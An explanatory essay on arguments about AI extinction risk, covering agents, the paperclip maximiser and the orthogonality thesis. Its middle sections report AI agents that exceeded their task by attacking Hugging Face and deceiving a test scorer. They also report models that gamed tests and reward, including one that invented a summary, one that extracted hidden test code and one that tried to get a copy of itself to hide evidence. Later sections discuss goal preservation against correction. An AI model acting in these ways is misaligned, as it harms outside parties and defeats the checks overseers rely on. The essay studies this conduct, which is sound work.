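On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. A company turns it into an agent by putting it in a loop. The user types a request, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which replies with its next action. The loop runs until the model reports that it has finished, somebody interrupts it, or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

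An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions in a day. The students were right that each action is a response to a prompt, but the user writes only the first prompt. Software assembles the rest, and their contents depend largely on what the model has just done. In some systems, agents also give each other tasks, so even an agent's first instructions may come from another AI.

Waiting for a prompt doesn't limit what an agent does once it has one, just as a builder who only works when hired can still cut through a neighbour's water pipe to finish a job.

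The students expected an agent to check in after a while, and many products do ask permission before a risky step. Whether an agent asks depends on how the company trained the model and set up the loop. Another company, or the same company running a test, can let an agent work for days without asking anybody.

### Would it be like *Terminator*?

In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, treats humanity as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser doesn't need to be self-aware, hate anyone or build humanoid robots. But Skynet attacks when people try to switch it off, and a paperclip maximiser might do the same.

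A common way to explain harm without hatred is to compare people to ants. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, whose writer is not yet convinced of the danger, uses the example of a construction crew that finds an ant hill on the site of a planned skyscraper. The builders have nothing against ants, but they will still destroy the hill.

The objection that a program isn't conscious is harder to set aside. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that a language model has no mind and so can't decide anything, including to wipe out humanity. The article calls the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 a simulation of thought, combined with bad computer security. But simulating an activity sometimes amounts to doing it. A program that simulates a chess player wins real games, and these agents broke into real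 computers.

The Hinternet makes a more careful argument. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the question of whether an AI really wants anything as irrelevant, but the essay holds that the answer matters for predicting what the AI will do. This could well be true. An animal in pain may do things that nobody who had watched it only when it was well would expect, and a conscious AI might likewise behave differently from an unconscious one in a new situation. So consciousness may affect which goals an AI has and how it pursues them. But an AI can pursue a goal without being conscious, as Stockfish does.

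### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The incident began with a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit it and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a round of these tests with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the agents got impossible tasks by mistake.

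Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

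Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't put in place the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

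The August investigation found that agents joined in the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They had written this in their *chains of thought*, the running notes a model produces as it works. This corrects part of the early reporting by Fortune (2026), which said in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data and might not even have considered this cheating.

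The agents don't seem to have been malicious, but that didn't protect Hugging Face. OpenAI had said from the start that they weren't malicious, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they put a lot of work into deceiving the scorer.

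The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI defined the scope and could redact confidential material, though the investigators say they mentioned every important redaction. A model's chain of thought is imperfect evidence of motive because it may not reflect what produces the model's behaviour. But in this case the chains of thought fit what the agents did, which was to spend days trying one way after another to get past the scorer.

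### "OpenAI told a model to do some hacking"

When dvd, the instructor of a summer class, described the incident to the students, none of them had heard of it or were impressed by it. They saw no misalignment in it, and dvd sums up their reaction as "OpenAI told a model to do some hacking and then it did some hacking."

They had a point about the setting, because OpenAI had asked for hacking and reduced the safeguards, and the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a workaround. The same behaviour would be more alarming from a model that had been summarising emails.

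But OpenAI had asked the agents to break into practice software, not into another company. A trainee locksmith told to open a practice lock for an exam doesn't have permission to burgle a warehouse to find out how the examiner marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The task alone doesn't explain the behaviour, since Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

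The class may have been reacting to a thin description of the incident. dvd, the instructor, spent little time on it and admits to perhaps not explaining it well, partly because it is hard to convey what a sealed test environment is. dvd guessed that the students would have reacted differently if the model had been taking a physics exam and had hacked its way out to steal the answer key. The case also seemed minor to them because it caused no serious damage. Even so, the agents went outside their task to get a better result on it.

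Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers sceptical of AI doom, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But the writers accept that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, and they see cause for concern. They add that the agents had learned these tactics, which is compatible with the standard answer that such behaviour comes from training.

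One reader told dvd that anyone who can retell this story without misalignment has redefined words like "goal" until they have no bearing on safety. This is a little unfair, since the students also predicted that an agent would be reactive and lack the persistence needed for continuing harm. But these agents kept going for days after their first prompt. People had started all of them, but one agent sent others hundreds of assignments that no person had written. When investigators sampled 30 agents at random, nine had worked on tasks that began with that agent.

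### How long a goal lasts

The objection is stronger when it concerns lasting goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two very different things. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation, along with a sense of self and a deep urge to survive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. He writes that without a request, these systems will "sit there impassively until the end of time".

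Much of what happened in July fits this description. The agents were trying to pass a test, and activity on their message board dropped sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July. There is no sign that they cared about continuing to exist for its own sake, and some deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. Boudry would be right that no animal survival instinct was at work. But the agents' narrow goal didn't limit them to narrow methods, and the methods they used harmed an outside company.

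A project can also continue after the agent that started it stops. The agent that set up the message board handed its research to a later one, which had the same task and a larger budget. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The news site CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Habits a model acquires in training stay with it in every later run, even if it remembers nothing of the earlier ones.

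Persistence also varies between models. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators call "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent. These shares don't measure how likely each model is to misbehave, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI ran and what tasks they had. Still, it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general has wants, yes or no, when models may differ so much in how persistently they pursue a goal.

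The incident is good evidence that AI agents can work past obstacles to pursue an outcome, which the first of the extinction argument's five steps requires. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps. Christiano and Wiblin think it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. That depends on how persistent later models become and what they pursue, which nobody can tell from the July transcripts.

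## Would it not understand what we meant?

It very probably would. Language models already cope well with vague requests, and a superintelligence should do better still. But an AI that understands perfectly what people want could still be dangerous if it isn't motivated to act on it.

### Iron from blood

Human blood contains iron, so a paperclip maximiser that ran short of steel might start extracting iron from people. As dvd explained to a reader, the 2026 students thought that an AI able to design a system for harvesting haemoglobin, the protein that holds the iron, would be too smart to misread the request. They accepted that somebody might order an AI to kill everyone, but thought people could control that danger as they control nuclear and biological weapons.

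The standard answer is that knowing what someone wants doesn't give an agent a reason to provide it. A con artist understands that a widow wants to keep her savings, and uses that knowledge to take them. Similarly, an AI could predict exactly what the factory owner would say about the blood, and conclude only that he might try to stop it.

A 2017 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses contraception as its example. Matthew Barnett quotes the passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a critique of the institute's views. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex led to children. People who understand this origin of their desires go on wanting what they wanted before, and don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

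The comparison is imperfect because natural selection has no intentions and nobody trained people to serve it, whereas companies train language models to do what users mean. Contraception is good evidence that an intelligent creature can understand its origins and still pursue its own goals, but we can infer little from it about how often a trained AI would.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

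Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by giving it a point whenever its camera detects no dirt. The robot learns to put a cloth over the camera. The company wanted a clean floor, but it rewarded the robot for not detecting dirt. AI safety researchers call choosing the wrong objective in this way a failure of *outer alignment*.

The company then pays somebody to inspect the floor after every session, so that the robot scores only when the floor really is clean. But all the training rooms have white floors and dark dirt, and the robot learns to remove dark patches. It scores perfectly in training, but in a customer's home it scrubs the pattern off a rug. This time the company rewarded the right thing but the robot learned the wrong goal, which is a failure of *inner alignment*.

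More intelligence wouldn't fix either problem by itself. A brilliant robot might work out that the company wanted clean floors, but if it is motivated only by dark patches, knowing this wouldn't change its goal. Its understanding could even make the fault harder to find. If it knew that inspectors would retrain it for damaging rugs, it could leave the rugs alone during inspections and scrub them afterwards.

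The students' objection is much stronger when it concerns instructions. If training has produced an AI that reliably does what its users mean, the factory owner can safely type "make as many paperclips as you can", because the AI will fill in the limits he left out. For the story to end badly, something must have gone wrong in training, before he typed anything.

### Nobody asked for paperclips

In a Twitter exchange in October 2022, Yudkowsky called the lesson of the popular paperclip story "false and not valuable". A puzzled reader asked about the exchange in a forum post, *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* In the popular story, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well, whereas in Yudkowsky's version nobody asks for paperclips. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer*, formerly titled "Paperclip maximizer", the makers give the AI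 some other goal, and it ends up with one that looks completely arbitrary to people. The newer name doesn't imply that anyone wanted the product.

An AI could come to value something as odd as a shape, the argument goes, because training leaves it valuing some pattern that happened to go along with high scores. While the AI is weak, the easiest way to get more of the pattern is to do what the trainers reward, so it looks well behaved. Once it can rearrange matter as it likes, it can search for whatever fits the pattern and takes the fewest resources to make. That might be a tiny molecular structure, repeated as often as possible, that happens to look a little like a paperclip. Similarly, a liking for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit and now leads some of them to diet cola.

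A better order from the owner might have saved everyone in Bostrom's factory, but even a perfect order wouldn't help in Yudkowsky's version, because the makers don't know how to get any chosen goal into the AI.

Yudkowsky mentioned an AI making endless paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, about five months before Bostrom's paper went online, but the passage doesn't explain how the AI got its goal. Yudkowsky believes he wrote a fuller message earlier, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Without that message, it is hard to show that Bostrom's version misread his and wasn't a separate idea.

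Yudkowsky's version also depends on a disputed premise, that developers have very little control over what an AI comes to value. If they have a fair amount of control, they should get something close to what they wanted. The wiki entry's answer is that a near miss could lose most of what people care about. For example, an AI that valued smiles as a sign of happiness might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. But that again assumes an agent that pushes one measure as far as it will go, and an AI with many roughly human concerns might not do that.

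### Models that know and cheat anyway

Existing models sometimes know what people want and do something else. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, as the robot with the cloth did. NIST, the US government's standards agency, explains that developers who use reinforcement learning must design training tasks carefully to prevent this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to the gap between complex human goals and the simplified scores that models learn from.

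In 2025 METR reported that leading models hacked their reward in 0.7 per cent of runs on its general set of tasks, but in over 30 per cent of runs on research engineering tasks. The models also showed awareness that users didn't intend this, according to the summary in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper about cheating in tests of hacking skill. Palisade Research tested OpenAI's o3 at chess against a stronger opponent and found that it cheated in 88 per cent of its games. In separate trials, reported in *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, o3 often cheated even when instructed not to.

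This is a problem for the students' view, because an AI that knows it is breaking the rules hasn't misunderstood them. But the big difference between METR's two rates suggests that cheating depends heavily on the task and that models aren't always looking for a chance to cheat.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tried to find out where the habit comes from. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, the model had to complete a batch of small jobs, including a summary of an article, but the file for that job was empty. According to the prompt, a program would check only loosely that every job had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file was empty, read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article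 that didn't exist.

The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four cheated more after the training, with relative increases from 32 to 170 per cent. On the coding tasks, the rate rose by an average of 301 per cent, to about four times what it had been. Telling models not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting them give up on an impossible task, reduced the cheating substantially but didn't end it.

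Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the untrained models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. In some of the settings, it is also unclear what the user wants. When one of a program's tests expects a wrong answer, a model that makes the program pass it may be cheating, or may be interpreting the test as part of the user's request. The invented summary is harder to excuse, because no user would want a summary when there was nothing to summarise.

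By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tests consist of over 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

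| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond what these tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

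These models behaved as if they wanted to pass a test, not make squiggles, and their cheating may not reflect a settled goal. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity inside three models that tracks how badly a task is going. They identified it using everyday stories that contained no cheating. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the steps leading up to a cheat. When the researchers weakened it moderately in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the model cheated less, but weakening it too much made the model start misreading failed tests as passes.

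On this account, a cheating model is more like a student who knows the rules but copies when an exam is going badly than like an agent with an alien goal. The result differed in another model, GPT-OSS-20B. There, the pattern was stronger in runs that ended in cheating than in honest successes, but it could not be used to distinguish cheating from honest failure.

### Did language models solve half the problem?

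Barnett thinks people who worry about AI should have learned something from GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when he wrote in 2023. MIRI's researchers had long used examples of machines taking instructions literally. In one of Yudkowsky's, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

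Unlike the broom, GPT-4 generally did what people meant, and it gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett separates two problems: producing something that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and making an AI pursue the good ones. He argues that MIRI's researchers presented both as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first.

Barnett argues that GPT-4 gives its judgements about human values when asked, so developers can use them. They could, for instance, have a later model rate the outcomes of another AI's plans. This goes further than saying that GPT-4 understands human values, since a system could understand them and lie about them or stay silent. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he leaves open how hard it would be to make an AI care. He concludes that MIRI should see alignment as somewhat easier than it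 once did.

The usual reply is that making an AI care about what we meant was always the hard part. Soares has written that he long saw the "lion's share" of the problem as pointing a powerful AI at any target at all. He also recalls predicting, before GPT-4, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than others, so their good answers didn't surprise him. But the older texts do support Barnett. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences would be "no easy task", and he explained the flood in *Fantasia* by saying that Mickey had left things out of the broom's objective. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early.

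Other critics say Barnett and MIRI's writers mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgements ordinary people give when asked. MIRI's writers often mean what people would want if they knew far more and had thought for much longer, which no chatbot can supply by imitating today's opinions. Barnett replies that this sets the bar too high. Yudkowsky himself has written that when he calls alignment difficult, he means that it is difficult to get an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone, and ordinary moral judgement is enough to rule out killing everyone.

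A more practical difficulty is that even a good judge may fail when an AI searches for plans that it wrongly approves. Suppose a model approves one in every 10,000 terrible plans it is shown. If a person shows it ten terrible plans, the chance that any gets through is about 0.1 per cent. If a powerful AI shows it a million, about 100 get through, and an AI that is trying to get a high rating will find them. Researchers have seen a milder form of this when training language models against another model's ratings. Past a certain point, the ratings keep rising while the answers get worse. So Barnett may be right that GPT-4 is as good a judge as most people, but it might still be unsafe to let a superintelligence maximise GPT-4's approval.

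### Is alignment already happening?

Some optimists have since gone further than Barnett and argue that developers are largely succeeding at making AI follow their intentions. In the classic story, training models harder on imperfect scores should make them drift away from what people want. The optimists argue that models have instead become better at following instructions as training has intensified. They also point out that many famous cases of AI deception come from tests that hint that somebody wants the AI to deceive. In one test, a trading program gets an illegal tip while its colleagues tell it that everyone is counting on it. In tests like this, misconduct falls to almost nothing when the instructions clearly discourage it.

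Evidence supports this view. *Every Model Cheats* describes a test of 13 models in which the newest Claude models never took the available exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took them 13.9 per cent of the time. Closing loopholes in the test environment cut the exploits by 87.7 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that Claude models cheated least, though they still cheated sometimes. If developers can push the rate this low, training doesn't inevitably produce cheating.

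But critics have counterexamples too. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 per cent of the time, even though it had been told in the prompt to report when a task was impossible. Another critic described asking ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and getting convincing quotations that weren't in the document. Optimists put this down to error, since a made-up quotation will naturally resemble the one the user wanted. Progress has also been uneven across companies. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated a lot in June 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, knowing that this was outside their task.

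A fall in cheating would also be hard to interpret. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An AI that shares its users' aims could get the same score as one that only understands them well enough to pretend to share them. A good score therefore can't show which kind of AI was tested without some way of checking what is happening inside the model.

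### A defective product

The students' objection does refute the genie, the AI that kills people because it takes a sentence too literally. Such an AI is a poor guide to systems that learn from human language. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* makes the related point that nobody writes a faulty utility function by using a language model in the normal way. On that view, many very high estimates of extinction risk come from a time when people could barely imagine an advanced AI that wasn't a paperclip maximiser, and should be lowered. Anyone who believed the second step of the extinction argument mainly because of the genie should believe it less.

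The objection doesn't deal with an AI that has learned the wrong goal. The students already had a good way to describe such an AI, because they blamed the harm that chatbots do on defects in the product, like bad brakes in a new car. A reader asked dvd why a paperclip maximiser couldn't be a defective product too, and dvd thought the students would answer that it was too clever for that. But the defect would be in the machine's goal, and a machine can have the wrong goal even if it understands perfectly what we meant.

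## Would it not realise that the goal is dumb?

It might, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. An AI could be extremely good at reaching its goal without ever considering whether the goal is worthwhile, or it could consider the question and not care about the answer.

This objection is that such a clever AI would see that a universe full of paperclips is worthless and would find something better to do. It differs from the objection about extracting iron from blood, where the students expected the AI to grasp what its owner meant. Here the AI knows exactly what it is doing, and its owner may even have ordered it.

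Johnson's students asked this directly. dvd suspects that many of the 2026 students, like many people generally, hold an "intuitive moral realism". Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. The students' version adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know these truths and follow them. dvd never asked the class whether someone who set out to build a malicious, blood-harvesting AI could succeed, but guesses that at least some would have said no.

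### What the thesis claims

The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

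People easily project their own motives onto other minds. Bostrom illustrates this with Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never wondered why a giant insect would find her attractive, and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman rather than a response in the people looking at her. People may make the same mistake when they call a goal dumb. Counting the grains of sand on a beach seems pointless to us because of what we care about, and an AI need not care about the same things.

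The thesis draws partly on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that it is raining gets you to pick up an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact about human suffering and carry on as before, unless it already wanted something that those facts affected.

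Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become very intelligent without ever forming them. He also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still be superb at planning.

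Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is a possible mind. The strong form adds that such a mind needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own motives. Both forms concern which minds are possible, not which minds training will produce, and Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might not be easy in practice.

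### Titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the thesis in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, with the example of a woman who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She works out where to buy titanium, how to cut it and whom to hire. She may find the cubes boring, but she doesn't stop making them unless something else would pay as well. Her mind can therefore do all the thinking that cube-making requires, even if the cubes bore her.

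A second mind could do the same calculations but have no family and no wages. It would take whichever action it calculates will lead to the most cubes. It wouldn't give up out of boredom, because boredom plays no part in how it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that whatever one mind could work out for pay, another could work out and do for its own sake. Arbital makes the same argument with aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to earn the money, and they would still remember to eat.

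A traditional chess program shows that being able to calculate something is different from being driven by it. A programmer could make the program pick the move with the worst score instead of the best, and the same search would then work as well for losing as it did for winning.

It is less clear that the step holds for a mind without separate parts. The woman with the cubes grew up curious, sociable and keen not to fail, and we don't know whether anyone could acquire her abilities without motives like these. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they treat intelligence and values as completely separate.

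Arbital's answer is that a paperclip maximiser could do deliberately what people do out of curiosity. If studying electromagnetism tends to lead to better factories, a clever maximiser would know this and study it. That is convincing for a mind that is already very intelligent, but it doesn't explain how a mind could become so intelligent while caring only about paperclips. An AI might need wider interests to get there, but those interests needn't include people, just as a tiger's many values don't include the welfare of deer.

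The cube argument therefore supports the weak form well, but the strong form is more open. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at planning than a mind that made paperclips for pay. The cube argument gives no reason to expect such a handicap, but nobody has built a superintelligence to test this on.

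### The pacifist and the pill

An intelligent AI could surely think about its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already has, as Bostrom argued in 2003. A paperclip maximiser's only standard is therefore the number of paperclips. If it expects a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to protecting ecosystems, it keeps its goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out this reasoning in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

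Arbital illustrates the point by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want anyone to die. Telling him that he would be perfectly happy with his new desires wouldn't change his mind, because he judges the pill by the values he has now.

An agent may still change its goal when its present goal favours the change. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 100,000 trillion paperclips. The maximiser obeys because this will result in more paperclips. Bostrom gives less dramatic cases, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping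 its promises so that others will trade with it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, disputes the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up the goal of making paperclips at noon isn't neglecting that goal at 12:01, because it no longer has it. There is never a moment when the agent has a goal and fails to take the means to it. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors adds that an agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who would do it. Arguments about AI can't rely on this reason, because they don't assume moral realism. The pacifist is therefore a slightly misleading example, since he presumably thinks killing is wrong, whereas a paperclip maximiser doesn't think a shortage of paperclips is wrong.

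An agent deciding whether to change its goal still has the old one, so if it picks actions by their effect on paperclips, it will reject the change. This prediction depends only on how the agent chooses, so it holds even if the paper is right about what rationality forbids, as it may well be. The more doubtful assumption is that an AI would choose everything this way. An AI with habits from training and no single clear goal might drift into new goals without ever deciding to.

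### Would moral truth change its mind?

There may be a standard for judging goals, other than paperclips, that any intelligent mind would discover. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values. The argument has some force, because we can imagine a brilliant mind that understands everything except evolution, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. Likewise, being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser may give us little reason to expect one.

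But a paperclip maximiser has a reason to correct mistakes in mathematics that it may not have for mistakes in morality. If it gets its sums wrong, its factories fall down and it makes fewer paperclips, whereas it could be wrong about the value of happiness and still make just as many.

Moral realism also isn't enough by itself. Häggström argues that three claims must all be true before we can expect morality to stop the paperclip maximiser:

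1. *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
2. *Moral cognitivism*, in the version he needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
3. *Moral internalism*, again in a strong version: any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each claim had an even chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true would be one in eight.

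The third claim assumes that moral knowledge has a strong influence on action. A man can believe that he ought to visit his sick mother and still stay on the sofa. He probably feels some urge to go, so a defender could say that moral knowledge always moves people a little. An AI might not feel even that. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that could get top marks in an ethics exam, because it is better than people at calculating which action is the most moral, but would still choose whichever action leads to the most cubes. *Against Coercion* itself observes that moral agents can break moral laws, unlike laws of physics.

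A moral realist may reply that this AI only knows what people say about ethics, and that a mind that truly understood why suffering is bad would want to prevent it. Bostrom answers that this could be true without making us any safer, because an AI could be brilliant at planning and still lack whatever ability a full understanding of morality requires. Arbital similarly points out that refusing to call such a machine intelligent, or to say that it understands, wouldn't make it less powerful.

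Even if all three claims were true, objective morality might not favour humanity. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, an AI that acted on this would have a strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are probably far from the best arrangement for this, so the AI would kill us. Häggström quotes a compromise from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which nearly all of the accessible universe goes to producing pleasure and people keep the Milky Way.

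### The general and the foot soldier

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence could escape human control assumes it has *general* intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but they think the two can't be combined to support a conclusion about one machine.

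Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. A chess program never considers losing on purpose, but it isn't dangerous either. To threaten anyone, it would have to look beyond the board and think about its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also ask whether winning matters.

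Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary that it could have the first thought but not the second. A defender could say that the program would be unable to reflect on its goal, wouldn't bother to, would never revise it, or would revise it and not act on the new one. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

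Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, though he leaves open how often it would. But considering a thought doesn't mean concluding that it is true. An intelligent person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and is less likely than an unintelligent one to believe it. If the program measures importance only in Go victories, it will consider whether anything is more important than winning and correctly conclude, by its own measure, that nothing is. It would conclude otherwise only if "important" had an objective meaning that the program was bound to respect, which brings back the Tall Order.

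Häggström also suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want. The nearest human equivalent to the machine he describes, which keeps its goal, is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

Häggström has the stronger argument on whether the two claims fit together. An AI may need a very wide view of the world to find ways to achieve its goal, but that view doesn't by itself change the goal. The human evidence is also weaker than it looks. A lawyer who gives up her career to look after her children already cared about them, so she hasn't compared work and family by a neutral standard.

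The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximiser couldn't see beyond its narrow goal and recognise that preserving ecosystems was better. Häggström answered that such an AI would never really have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this is a bit circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a single, fixed final goal. An AI with several loosely connected concerns might revise its goals much as the lawyer did, but people would be safe only if some of those concerns included them.

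Müller and Cannon conclude by accepting that they could be wrong and that the stakes make the risk worth investigating. They also think that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Minds trained on human writing

A more practical reason to expect an AI to reject a dumb goal is that it may have learned from people who would. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, nearly all of it by people who would think a life devoted to paperclips absurd. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that these models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, and argues that we can't assume a superintelligence's would be primitive. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) likewise argues that language models don't have the arbitrary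 goals of the classic arguments, though it warns of other risks.

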